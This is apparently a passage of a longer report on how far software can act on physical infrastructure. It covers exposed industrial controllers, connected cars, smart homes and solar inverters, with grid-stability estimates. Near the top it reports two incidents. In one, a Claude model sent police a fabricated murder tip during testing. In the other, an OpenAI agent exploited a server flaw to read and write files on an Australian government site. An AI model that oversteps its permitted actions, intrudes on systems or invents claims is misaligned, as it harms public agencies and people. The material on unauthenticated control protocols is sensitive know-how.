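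In practice, the arrangement also needs a bank, a registered agent and someone to sign tax forms. A program could perhaps pay people to fill these roles, but any of them could quit or report it. Finding a human owner willing to follow the program's advice is easier, is legal almost everywhere and gives the program nearly as much influence.

### Two AI agents on government sites

In 2026 two AI companies disclosed that their agents had done things nobody had asked for on government websites. Both agents used pages open to anyone.

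The first case involved a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. On July 18, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page about a murder, the model filled in the tip form, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

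The tip had no effect on the investigation. Police later found it marked as spam in the site's records. Nobody had forwarded it to them, and they learned of it only on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. They called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases, some involving federal and state websites. The company says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". That is fair for the tip, but partly because of luck, since a more plausible message might have taken up detectives' time. A tip form has to accept anonymous messages, so it can't require a digital ID.

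In the second case, on June 19, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a site that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

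A page meant to let the public read some statistics had a flaw that also let a stranger's program read private files and write new ones. A list of official interfaces would have missed this access, so the accuracy of any estimate of reach based on such lists depends partly on how well the owners have secured the interfaces.

News of the breach travelled slowly:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
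| June 19 | The agent broke in |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed an inbox for tips about security flaws |
| September 11 | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, saw the email |
| September 15 | The agency confirmed the flaw |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learned of it |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency about the incident, including at least 29 days after its staff had documented it. Its security team had found the incident while reviewing billions of past test and training runs.

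Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government plans to create an AI regulator that could penalise companies for not reporting such incidents quickly.

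## How industrial control works and how much of it is online

An industrial control system consists of the controllers, screens and networks that run a plant, a pipeline or a power grid. The computer that runs a dosing pump, for example, is part of such a system, and engineers designed it for a few people inside one building. Many of these systems now accept commands from far away, and a small share respond to connections from anyone on the internet.

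### One control loop

Suppose 100 cubic metres of water an hour flow through the town's water works, and each cubic metre needs 2 grams of chlorine. That comes to 200 grams an hour. If a litre of the works' hypochlorite contains 125 grams of chlorine, the pump has to feed in 1.6 litres an hour.

Many times a second, the programmable logic controller (PLC) reads its sensors (a flow meter and a chlorine analyser), runs its program and sends a new signal to the pump. If the flow rises by 10%, the pump speeds up by 10%. If the analyser measures 0.8 milligrams of chlorine per litre and the target is 1.0, the program raises the dose a little, waits for the treated water to reach the analyser, and corrects again. The pump is the loop's actuator, the part that turns a signal into a physical change.

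Staff watch all this on an operator screen, where they can change the target or stop the pump. A supervisory system collects readings from several sites, such as the town's wells and storage tanks, and can usually send commands back. Managers on the office network see a copy of the readings.

| Part | Can it change the dose? |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Indirectly, because a false reading makes the PLC correct a problem that doesn't exist |
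| PLC | Yes, directly |
| Pump | Yes, and staff can often switch it by hand |
| Operator screen | Yes, by changing the target or stopping the pump |
| Engineer's computer | Yes, by replacing the PLC's program |
| Supervisory system | Usually, and at many sites at once |
| Office network | Normally not, unless it has a path to one of the others |

How hard a limit is to get around depends on where the engineers put it. An operator screen might reject any target above 4 milligrams per litre, but if that limit exists only in the screen's software, a program that sends commands straight to the PLC can bypass it. A limit in the PLC's program is harder to get around, but someone with the engineer's software can remove it.

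The PLC can work without the computers above it, so if the operator screen crashes, the pump keeps following the last target. This helps during an outage, but a wrong target also stays in effect until somebody notices.

### Independent safety systems

Refineries and chemical plants usually add a safety system that is separate from the controls used to run the process. It has its own sensors, controller and valves, and it shuts the process down if the pressure in a vessel passes a fixed limit.

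Suppose the ordinary controls let the pressure rise too far once every ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in 100. A dangerous overpressure should then happen about once in 1,000 years. This holds only if the two systems fail independently. If the same faulty sensor feeds both, or an intruder can reprogram both from one computer, a dangerous overpressure could happen once every ten years or more often.

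A safety system limits how much damage remote commands can do, but it doesn't prevent disruption. Someone who raises the pressure to the safety limit can still make the system shut down the plant.

Water works more often rely on simple physical limits that no command can change. A small pump can't deliver a huge chemical dose, and many plants feed the pump from a tank that holds only about a day's supply.

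### Why a controller obeys strangers

Industrial devices exchange messages in fixed formats called protocols. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), a study from the security-ratings company Bitsight, calls Modbus the most widespread protocol for industrial sensors and actuators. In Modbus, which dates from 1979, a command to change a target dose contains little more than a device number, a code meaning "write", the number of the memory slot that holds the target, and the new value. It has no place for a password or the sender's name.

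A programmable logic controller (PLC) can't verify who sent it a command. This made sense when commands travelled along a cable inside the plant, because anyone who could send one was already in the building. Engineers later put the same messages in internet packets without adding a way to check the sender.

Other protocols have the same weakness. IEC 104, which utilities use to operate substations, has no built-in way to verify who sent a message. Most utilities that use DNP3, a standard protocol in North American water and electricity, still don't use its secure version.

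Secure versions exist for almost all of the 15 protocols that Umbelino studied, but few sites use them. Industrial control equipment can stay in service for 20 to 30 years, and owners are reluctant to change equipment that works. Some secure versions need new hardware, and many rely on digital certificates that someone has to issue and renew.

An outsider may not need to know the industrial protocol, because more than 80% of the exposed industrial devices that the scanning company Censys found also run an ordinary service, such as a web page or remote login (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*).

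### Routes from outside

The most open route is direct exposure, in which a PLC or an operator screen has a public internet address and accepts connections from anyone. In October 2024 Censys found that anyone could use operator screens for the water networks of 268 US towns and cities without logging in (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025, *Censys*). The US Environmental Protection Agency and state officials then helped the utilities take more than 97% of the screens off the internet.

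Many exposed devices are online through a mobile modem. A pump house or an oil well may have no cable connection, so someone installs a modem like the one in a phone. Depending on the data plan and settings, anyone on the internet may be able to reach the equipment behind it. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports that about 70% of exposed industrial devices are on consumer and mobile networks. Pogorelec reports that Verizon's mobile network carries 10% of the devices and 27.5% of the exposed operator screens.

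In July 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that a utility's records may not list modems that operators, vendors or contractors have fitted. Udinmwen (2026), in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*, reports that hundreds of water controllers are open to the internet and that contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities realising.

Finding the owner from outside is also hard, because the IP address leads only to the phone company. A researcher can tell the phone company about an exposed controller, but the company has no authority over the controller's settings. The 268 towns were an unusually good case because Censys could work out whose screens it had found.

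Equipment makers and contractors also connect to their customers' machines to diagnose faults and update programs. They normally need an account, so fewer people can get in this way than through a device exposed directly to the internet, but one company's account may give access to hundreds of plants. Claroty, which sells secure remote access to industrial sites, examined more than 50,000 remotely accessible devices in 2024. It found that 55% of the organisations in its sample had at least four different remote-access tools on their industrial networks, and a third had at least six.

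The office network is another way in. A well-designed plant separates the office from the controls with a buffer network, which includes a server that holds copies of the readings. Staff who need to change something from home first log in to a guarded computer in the buffer. But plants often have other connections that nobody wrote down. Dragos, an industrial security firm, found undisclosed or uncontrolled outside connections at 53% of the customers it assessed in 2022.

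With cloud monitoring, the equipment starts the connection. Many newer controllers can send readings directly to a cloud service, Umbelino notes, and some services can send commands back over the same connection. An internet scan won't find such a controller, because it never has to respond to requests from unknown computers.

Surveys of remote access mostly count tools, connections or break-ins, so they don't show how many plants someone could operate from outside. But in a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, half of the industrial incidents respondents reported began with unauthorised access from outside. Security companies have an incentive to publish worrying figures, and the customers that ask Dragos, one such company, for an assessment may not be typical.

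### Counting exposed devices

A scanning company finds exposed devices by sending a connection request to every ordinary internet address. If something answers, the scanner tries to communicate with it in an industrial protocol. Censys checks about 200 chosen ports, or numbered channels, at every address each day, according to Durumeric and colleagues. It labels a device as industrial only if the device completes the protocol's opening exchange, and it removes a service that hasn't answered for 72 hours. The scanner doesn't try to get past a login or change anything.

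The published totals differ a lot:

| Source of the data | What it counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | Devices running industrial services or tools | Early 2026 | About 134,000 |
| Censys | The same | 2024 | About 129,000 |
| Bitsight | Addresses seen in a month, 13 protocols | Most of 2025 | About 170,000 |
| Bitsight | Addresses seen in a month, 15 protocols | 2025 | About 180,000 |
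| Shodan | Devices labelled as industrial | April 2024 | 111,100 |
| Shadowserver | Devices labelled as industrial | April 2024 | 61,700 |

The Shodan and Shadowserver figures come from Kopriva's *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet* (2024). Shodan is a search engine for connected devices, and Shadowserver is a non-profit security group.

None of these sources shows rapid recent growth. In 2025, Umbelino warned in *180,000 ICS/OT Devices and Counting* that the number of devices online might reach 200,000 in less than a year. The count for the same 13 protocols peaked in January 2025 and stayed near 170,000 for the rest of the year. The later figure of 180,000 includes two more protocols, so it isn't evidence of a new rise.

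The United States has more than 40,000 of the devices Censys found, about as many as all of Europe. Europe's share fell from 36.5% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026, mainly because of declines in France, Italy and Belgium. Bitsight also saw large falls in Belgium on several protocols during 2025, including 42% for Modbus, so the decline there is probably real.

The number of Rockwell Automation controllers exposed online has fallen by nearly half since 2020. Forescout (2026), a security company, used Shodan to count the American maker's controllers that answered on their usual port, and found 7,814 in March 2020 and 4,169 in June 2026. Its August scan found 4,407, of which 2,844 were in the United States, according to CyberScoop's *Despite federal warnings, thousands of U.S. industrial controllers used in water systems*. That 6% increase could easily be noise. Censys had found 5,219 Rockwell devices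 that spring, according to VPNCentral's *Censys warns 5,219 Rockwell and Allen-Bradley PLCs are exposed*, so the count varies more between scanners than it did between June and August.

### Why the counts differ

Part of the disagreement is about which devices count as industrial. Kopriva found that Censys labelled 237,200 devices as industrial in April 2024, but only 106,200 of them used one of the most common industrial protocols.

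Many of the devices control buildings. In the Censys data that Durumeric and colleagues checked, two protocols used mainly for heating, ventilation and lighting made up almost a quarter of about 141,000 confirmed services. Someone who can turn off an office's air conditioning can affect the physical world, but it is misleading to call that control of industry.

Some scanners don't check their matches carefully. In August 2024 Durumeric and colleagues tried to confirm what each search engine reported:

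| Protocol | Censys reported | Censys confirmed | Shodan reported | Shodan confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | 42,000 | 42,000 | 36,500 | 22,600 |
| Fuel-tank gauges | 10,000 | 8,400 | 299,000 | 2,900 |
| CODESYS, software that runs many makers' PLCs | 2,700 | 2,500 | 216,000 | 2,600 |
| Niagara Fox, for buildings | 21,600 | 20,000 | 7,400 | 5,000 |

Shodan labelled anything as CODESYS if it used a certain port and its reply contained the words "operating" and "system". Hundreds of thousands of ordinary web servers met both conditions. Durumeric and colleagues work for Censys, so they gain from this comparison, but their explanation is specific enough for others to check. Their table also includes poor results for Censys, which reported 21,000 devices on one protocol but could confirm only 7,500.

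Security researchers study attackers by putting decoys online that imitate controllers. Kopriva found that Censys had labelled 307 of the 106,200 devices it counted as decoys, but thought the real number was much higher. In August 2026, Censys (2026) removed more devices from its totals after deciding they probably weren't real industrial equipment.

Changing addresses can inflate the totals too. Mobile networks often give a modem a new address. If that happens once a week, a monthly count of addresses includes the pump connected to that modem four or five times. This probably explains part of the gap between Bitsight's figure and Censys's, since Censys drops old addresses after three days. Counts can also be too low, because one address may lead to a gateway with dozens of controllers behind it.

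After allowing for all this, a total of somewhere around 100,000 to 135,000 real devices seems most likely, including building controls.

### What share of controllers this is

Calculating the share of controllers that are online requires knowing how many exist. Umbelino says such totals are rarely available even for a single country, and uses industrial energy consumption as a substitute. Portugal has about 1,100 exposures for 86 terawatt-hours of industrial energy, or 13 per terawatt-hour, while Britain has 2,600 for 814 terawatt-hours, or about 3. But Britain's industrial energy use is only about 250 terawatt-hours in official statistics, which would give a ratio of about 10 and remove much of the difference.

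Siemens, the largest maker of PLCs, said in the late 2010s that about 30 million of its automation systems were in use. Market researchers often put its share of PLC sales at about a third, which suggests a world total of roughly 90 million.

Adding up the exposed devices that Durumeric and colleagues confirmed in Censys's data on nine protocols that PLCs commonly use gives about 62,000. Two-thirds of them use Modbus, which is also common in electricity meters and other equipment, so the number of exposed PLCs is probably lower.

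| Controllers in the world | If 62,000 are exposed | If all 134,000 exposed devices were PLCs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.21% | 0.45% |
| 90 million | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| 150 million | 0.04% | 0.09% |

The middle estimate is 0.07%, or roughly one controller in 1,500. It could easily be wrong by a factor of three, because nobody knows how many old Siemens systems are still running or how Siemens's sales compare with other makers' in units rather than money. Even the highest figure in the table is below 0.5%.

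#### Exposed, but perhaps harmless

The share overstates how many controllers a stranger could use to cause damage, because a scan only shows that a device responds, which doesn't mean it will carry out a stranger's commands. Some devices only report measurements, and some require a password. Many PLCs have a physical switch that blocks new programs sent over the network, although the PLC may still accept new target values.

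A scan can establish little about the controllers it finds. After attacks on US water systems in summer 2026, Forescout searched the affected cities and found 22 exposed Rockwell controllers, but couldn't tell whether they belonged to the utilities. Nineteen appeared to have a serious flaw that became public in 2017. An intruder could use it only if the controller had Modbus switched on, which Forescout couldn't confirm either.

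Still, an intruder can misuse a controller without finding an unusual flaw in it. In at least one of the attacks, according to CyberScoop, the intruders locked a utility out of its controllers by changing their passwords and addresses.

#### Reachable, but invisible to a scan

The same share greatly understates how much equipment software can operate from a distance. A scan detects only devices in the most open access class. It misses controllers that accept commands over a company's private cable, a vendor's support account or a cloud connection. A company could run all its machines from another continent without having any exposed devices.

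Owners may know little more about what they have online than outsiders can learn by scanning. Fewer than 10% of operational technology networks (the networks that monitor and run physical equipment) have any security monitoring, according to Dragos figures that Umbelino quotes. Without monitoring, a company may not notice that a contractor has added a connection.

Like any count of devices, this one also gives a village petrol station's fuel gauge the same weight as a controller that matters to a whole city.

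### Sites that people run from a distance

Some industries depend on remote operation because their equipment is spread over a large area. Owners of big wind farms control hundreds or thousands of turbines from one room. To reduce a turbine's output, a program or an operator sends it a lower power target, and the turbine's controller turns the blades to catch less wind. If the connection fails, the turbine can usually keep running. Repairing a broken gearbox requires a crew on site and often a crane.

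Pipelines work in a similar way. Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from the Gulf Coast to the New York area through about 5,500 miles of pipe, runs its pumps and valves from a control room in Georgia. Operators there can stop the flow within minutes. They can't patch a leak remotely, so the company also keeps crews along the route.

Most electrical substations have nobody on site. Utility staff open and close the circuit breakers from a control centre, usually over private fibre, radio or leased lines. Protective relays inside the substation automatically disconnect a damaged line in a fraction of a second.

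Grid operators have automated some of these commands completely, in the strictest sense of "no human hands". Every few seconds, their software calculates whether the grid has too much or too little power and sends new targets to power stations. The participating stations, which run some of the largest machines in the economy, adjust their output without anyone approving each change.

### Sites that keep outside commands out

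Federal rules require US nuclear plants to guard against cyberattacks on digital systems that matter for safety. Plants typically do so with a one-way link called a data diode, which has a light transmitter on the plant's side of an optical fibre and only a receiver on the other. An outside computer can receive readings such as the reactor's temperature but has no physical means of sending a command back over the link. The rules also require a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running.

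Some chemical plants, military sites and waterworks isolate their controls as well, with one-way links or no connection at all. Isolation is expensive to maintain because an engineer has to travel to the site for every repair and update. People can still carry malicious software in on a laptop or memory stick, as the attackers behind Stuxnet did at an Iranian nuclear site.

An isolated plant can still depend on equipment that software can reach. A nuclear plant, for example, sends out its electricity through substations that a utility operates remotely, and it normally draws power for its cooling pumps from the same grid. If the plant loses all power from the grid, the reactor shuts down and diesel generators have to run the pumps.

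## Vehicles, homes and power devices controlled from the cloud

An owner can unlock a connected car from another country. Like an industrial controller with cloud monitoring, the car opens a connection to its maker's servers and takes commands over that link. Most connected thermostats, locks and solar inverters (which turn a panel's output into grid electricity) work the same way.

### From a phone to a car door

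When the owner taps "unlock" in the car's app, roughly this happens:

1. The app sends the request to the maker's servers.
2. The servers check that the owner's account is linked to that car.
3. They send the command over the mobile network to a modem in the car, waking it if necessary.
4. A computer in the car checks that the command came from the maker and runs the motor in the lock.

Home devices usually connect through the household's router, which blocks most requests from outside but lets a device contact its maker.

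An owner's account controls one car or one house, but the maker's servers can send commands to every device the company has connected. The maker also decides which commands other companies' programs can use through its API, and how long the service lasts. In October 2025 Google ended app control for its oldest Nest thermostats. The thermostats still worked, but their owners had to adjust them by hand.

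| | What software can usually do remotely | What it usually can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Find it, lock or unlock it, warm it up, start it while parked, stop charging | Steer, brake, refuel, change a tyre |
| Home | Set the temperature, turn a bolt, start a loaded washing machine | Swing the door open, load the machine, mend a pipe |
| Solar panels and battery | Read and reduce output, change grid settings, charge or discharge the battery | Make power at night, clean the panels, replace a failed part |

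Some entries in the last column are physical limits. Others, such as steering, depend on how the maker has designed the car.

### Connected cars

More than three-quarters of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had a built-in mobile connection, according to Counterpoint Research's *Connected car revenue gap*. The share of all cars on the road is much lower because people keep cars for many years. Electronics Media's *Connected Car Forecast* puts it at 20.5% in 2024, or 362 million cars, and projects 43% by 2030.

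Berg Insight's *Number of Connected Cars with Embedded OEM Telematics Systems* (2025) gives a lower figure of 286.6 million at the end of 2024, but it counts only subscribers to connected services. The larger count includes cars whose owners have let the service lapse, and may better indicate how many cars software can reach, because a modem can still respond after the subscription ends.

In 2015, two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, gave the best-known demonstration of remote control over a moving car. They took control of a Jeep from a house miles away while a journalist drove it on a highway. They turned on the wipers and cut the transmission, so the accelerator stopped working. In a car park, they disabled the brakes at low speed. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and mailed their owners USB sticks with new software.

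Researchers later found flaws in carmakers' websites, which gave them less control over each car but access to far more cars. In June 2024 a group that included the researcher Sam Curry found that anyone with a Kia's license plate number could take over its remote functions in about 30 seconds. An intruder could also have got the owner's name, phone number and address. Curry explains in *Hacking Kia* that the attack worked on any Kia with the right hardware, with or without a subscription. The affected cars were made after 2013, according to Paganini (2024) in *Hacking Kia cars made after 2013 using just their license plate*.

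In November 2024 Curry and a colleague found a similar flaw at Subaru, and published it in January 2025. According to Curry's *Hacking Subaru*, it let them start, stop, lock, unlock and locate cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could also see where a car had been over the past year, to within five metres. They tested the flaw on a friend's car with her permission, and she got no notification when they unlocked it. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day, and nobody is known to have misused it.

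Curry doesn't say how many cars either flaw affected. Subaru sells more than 600,000 cars a year in the United States alone, so the flaw in its system probably affected millions. Neither flaw let anyone steer or brake a moving car.

The Subaru flaw gave outsiders the same access as an ordinary employee. One staff account could reach every customer's car because support staff need to be able to look up any of them. Curry doubts that anyone can secure a system that gives so many people such broad access.

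### Software updates

An over-the-air update can change much more than a remote command can. The maker puts new software on its servers, and the car downloads it, checks the maker's digital signature and usually installs it while parked. In 2018 Consumer Reports criticised the Tesla Model 3's long stopping distance. Tesla sent an update within days, and the magazine's test car then stopped from 60 miles an hour in 133 feet instead of 152.

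Tesla's app has no button for the brakes, but this update changed how they worked in every car that installed it. The maker of a device can therefore do more to it than the app's commands suggest.

Updates have also made recalls much easier. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars over their driver-assistance system and sent the fix over the air, so few owners had to do anything. But an update can't replace a cracked part, and a faulty update can quickly reach a whole fleet.

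### Robotaxis and their remote staff

Robotaxis are the clearest case of software moving vehicles on public roads. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had about 4,000 driverless cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It aimed to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In China, Baidu's service was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week by late 2025.

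Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Waymo's fleet makes up about one in 70,000 of the nearly 300 million vehicles in the United States.

Remote workers still help these cars. When a situation is unclear, a Waymo car requests advice from a worker, which it can accept or reject. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 such workers on duty in February, for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

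With 70 people on duty at all times, staff can help the cars for at most 11,760 hours a week. Spread over 400,000 rides, that is less than two minutes per ride on average. This average doesn't show how often staff step in, since two minutes could cover one long problem or a dozen quick questions.

Seven self-driving vehicle companies refused to tell US Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote staff intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Tesla said its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. The senator's office also describes a case in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information, so the car's ability to reject bad advice isn't a complete safeguard.

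A shortage of remote help can stop self-driving cars that are working properly. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. So many requests came in at once that some cars waited in the road, and Waymo suspended the service.

Robotaxis also need people to clean and repair them. In early 2026 Waymo was paying DoorDash drivers in Atlanta to close doors that passengers had left open, because the cars could not close them.

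### Thermostats, locks and appliances

Surveys in the mid-2020s found connected thermostats in roughly one in six US homes with internet access, and connected locks in about as many. The number of connected appliances is harder to estimate, because many people never connect the "smart" appliances they buy. LG said in 2023 that fewer than half of the smart appliances it had sold were online.

On a hot afternoon, an electricity company can raise the target temperature by a few degrees, through the thermostat makers' servers, in homes that have joined its scheme. The air conditioners then run less for a few hours, and the company pays the households a small reward. Owners can normally override the change, but during a grid emergency in Colorado in August 2022, about 22,000 Xcel Energy customers couldn't. They had agreed to this when they signed up, though many were surprised.

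If each of those homes saved about one kilowatt, they saved about 22 megawatts (MW) in total, which is useful but small compared with the output of a power station.

### Batteries, chargers and meters

Home batteries can supply power to the grid as well as reduce demand. In July 2025, companies in California instructed more than 100,000 home batteries to discharge at the same time. The batteries delivered an average of 535 MW for two hours, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. In a virtual power plant like this one, software runs many small devices as if they were one power station.

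Electric car chargers can also start and stop on command, which puts the grid at risk if they all respond at once. British rules therefore require new home chargers to wait for a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before responding to a signal. The delay spreads out the change in demand, so the grid has time to adjust.

Smart meters are different because the utility or energy supplier controls them, and the manufacturer usually doesn't. American utilities had about 119 million in 2022, or 72% of the country's electricity meters. Many contain a switch that can cut off a home's power remotely, for instance when a tenant moves out, which previously required a visit.

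Britain's smart-meter network limits mass disconnection by holding back a supplier's commands if they exceed a preset number. Turning the power back on may require someone in the home to press a button, so that a cooker doesn't come on in an empty kitchen.

### Who can command a solar inverter

The maker of a rooftop solar inverter usually has the most access to it and can update its software, change its settings and start or stop it, according to SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the consultancy DNV wrote for the solar trade association. Owners normally get a few basic functions. The grid operator, which has to keep the power system stable, usually has no direct access.

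At solar farms above one megawatt, the device maker normally loses its direct access once the site is running, and professional operators take over. An intruder in the maker's cloud therefore couldn't simply switch off all these sites, but they still aren't safe, as the attack on Polish energy sites in December 2025 showed.

SolarPower Europe assumes that 70% of home and small commercial solar systems are online, and thinks the true figure is above 90%. Some makers limit the warranty on systems that stay offline, which gives owners a reason to connect them.

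In 2025 Forescout examined equipment from six of the ten largest solar suppliers and found 46 new security flaws in products from three of them (Sungrow, Growatt and SMA). Some could have let an intruder take control of a maker's entire fleet of inverters. The three companies have fixed the flaws. Forescout also reviewed 93 earlier flaws in solar equipment and found that 38% were in monitoring devices, 25% in cloud systems and only 15% in the inverters themselves.

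In November 2025 a researcher reported a similar problem at another inverter maker, APsystems, which expected a fix to take about three months, according to pv magazine. The researcher estimated that finding a way into the inverters would have taken about three days without AI and one hour with it.

#### The inverters that stopped in November 2024

Manufacturers can also disable devices themselves. In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working and showed an error message. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* attributes the shutdown to Deye. It quotes Sol-Ark, the American company that sells Deye's hardware under its own name, as saying it had no control over Deye's actions. Sol-Ark had not supplied the affected units.

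Deye told heise online that only a few inverters had shown the message, all of them in the United States, and that it hadn't controlled them remotely. Nobody has published a reliable count. Deye's denial could be literally true if the inverters' own software contained a rule against running in that market, but the owners would have been left without solar power either way.

On another occasion, Deye sent an automatic update to its small balcony inverters, and some stopped supplying electricity, according to heise online's *Balcony power plants*. Most of the affected inverters seem to have lacked an external relay, which is a safety switch. Some owners received the update even though they had tried to block it.

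### Simulations of coordinated switching

Since one company can switch a very large number of devices, researchers have asked whether someone could use them to bring down a power grid. In 2018 Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor of Princeton University simulated an attacker who turns on thousands of hacked air conditioners and heaters at once. In their model of Poland's grid, a 1% rise in demand started a chain of line failures that cut off 86% of the load. They estimated that causing such a rise would take about 210,000 air conditioners.

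Power engineers thought this was much too pessimistic. In 2019 Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick simulated similar attacks on a model of a large North American grid that included more of the automatic protections real grids have. Some customers lost power, and the grid sometimes split into separate parts, but a complete blackout was unlikely.

The engineers' objection is convincing for a sudden change in demand on a healthy grid. Operators already plan for power stations to fail without warning, and losing a gigawatt has the same effect on the grid whether the cause is a broken turbine or a hacked inverter. But a power station rarely fails at the worst possible time and place, and an attacker could choose both. DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) reports no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

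### How many inverters make 3,000 megawatts?

Continental Europe's grid is designed to survive the sudden loss of 3,000 MW, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, according to the *System Defence Plan* (2022) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators. ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* describes the newer statistical method that operators now use to decide how much reserve they need, but EU rules keep 3,000 MW as the minimum.

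A typical home inverter supplies up to 5 kilowatts, so

3,000,000 kW / 5 kW = 600,000 inverters

Huawei, the largest supplier, shipped inverters with a total capacity of 114 gigawatts (GW) to Europe from 2015 to 2023, according to SolarPower Europe. That is about a third of all shipments. The association assumes that each maker can reach 70% of everything it has sold, which would give Huawei 80 GW. But this includes solar farms, where makers usually lose direct access. About 65% of Europe's solar capacity is on roofs. If the same is true of Huawei's equipment, its platform reaches about

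114 GW × 0.65 × 0.7 = 52 GW

This is 17 times the 3,000 MW limit, or the capacity of about ten million home inverters. Even if the estimate is several times too high, one company's servers can control far more capacity than 600,000 home inverters have.

#### Time of day

The 52 GW is what the inverters could supply in full sun everywhere at once. At night, switching them off would do almost nothing. ENTSO-E has published scenarios for how much solar power the grid carries at different times. Huawei's reachable share of all solar capacity is about 15% (a third of shipments × 0.65 × 0.7), which gives these rough results:

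| Scenario | All solar output | Output that Huawei's platform reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Highest demand, 2022 | 8.5 GW | 1.3 GW |
| Most wind and sun, 2022 | 38.5 GW | 5.7 GW |
| Lowest demand, 2030 | 10 GW | 1.5 GW |
| Most wind and sun, 2030 | 125 GW | 18.5 GW |

The platform exceeds 3,000 MW only in strong sunlight. Europe has added a lot of solar since 2022, so a sunny day now falls somewhere between the two "most wind and sun" rows.

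#### Automatic protection

Losing more than 3,000 MW doesn't necessarily cause a blackout. When supply suddenly falls, the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 hertz. Below 49.8 hertz, the grid automatically disconnects factories that have agreed to be cut off and pumps at hydroelectric plants. Below 49 hertz, it starts cutting off ordinary customers. In ENTSO-E's simulations, these steps worked for sudden losses of up to 5% of demand, or 10,000 to about 22,000 MW depending on the scenario.

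Some automatic responses make a fall in frequency worse. Many older generators, including solar units, disconnect themselves when the frequency drops, which removes supply when the grid is already short of it. ENTSO-E counted about 19 GW of capacity that would disconnect between 49.8 and 49 hertz.

Forescout cites earlier research that an attacker would need to control only 4.5 GW to push the grid's frequency down to 49 hertz, which it calculates is less than 2% of Europe's solar capacity. That figure looks far too low for a single switch-off. When two French nuclear plants tripped in 2023, the grid lost 2.66 GW and the frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz, according to SolarPower Europe. ENTSO-E simulated losses of up to 20 GW at times of low demand, and no ordinary customers were cut off. Switching inverters off and on repeatedly might do more damage than a single loss of the same size,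 since it could interfere with the grid's recovery.

Christoph Podewils, who heads a group of European solar manufacturers, told DW that 10 GW would be enough for "major disruptions". His members would gain from limits on Chinese rivals, but his figure is more consistent with ENTSO-E's simulations than Forescout's is.

#### Location and voltage

ENTSO-E's simulations treat the whole grid as a single point, so they don't account for where the loss happens. They also assume that the grid does not split into separate parts. A gigawatt lost in one region can overload the lines that bring in replacement power, even if the continent as a whole has plenty.

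Voltage is a separate problem. An inverter can raise or lower the local voltage without changing how much energy it supplies. SolarPower Europe warns that if many inverters switched between raising and lowering it at the same time, the swings might trip the protection on nearby power stations. It says a targeted attack on 3 GW of capacity could have significant effects, but it has kept the details of its simulations secret, so outsiders can't check them.

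The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, shows how much location and voltage matter, although a cyberattack didn't cause it. Rising voltage made generators disconnect one after another, which raised the voltage further. The grid lost just over 2.5 GW before the peninsula lost synchronization with the rest of Europe, according to pv magazine, and automatic load shedding then failed to prevent the collapse. Hardly anyone noticed when France lost slightly more in 2023.

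Investigators listed at least 15 factors that contributed to the Iberian blackout, and ENTSO-E's president said the problem was voltage control rather than renewable energy, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). The investigators also had trouble finding out how rooftop solar had operated that day, because local grid companies had no production data for generators below one megawatt and only two inverter makers volunteered their data.

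## What past cyberattacks did physically

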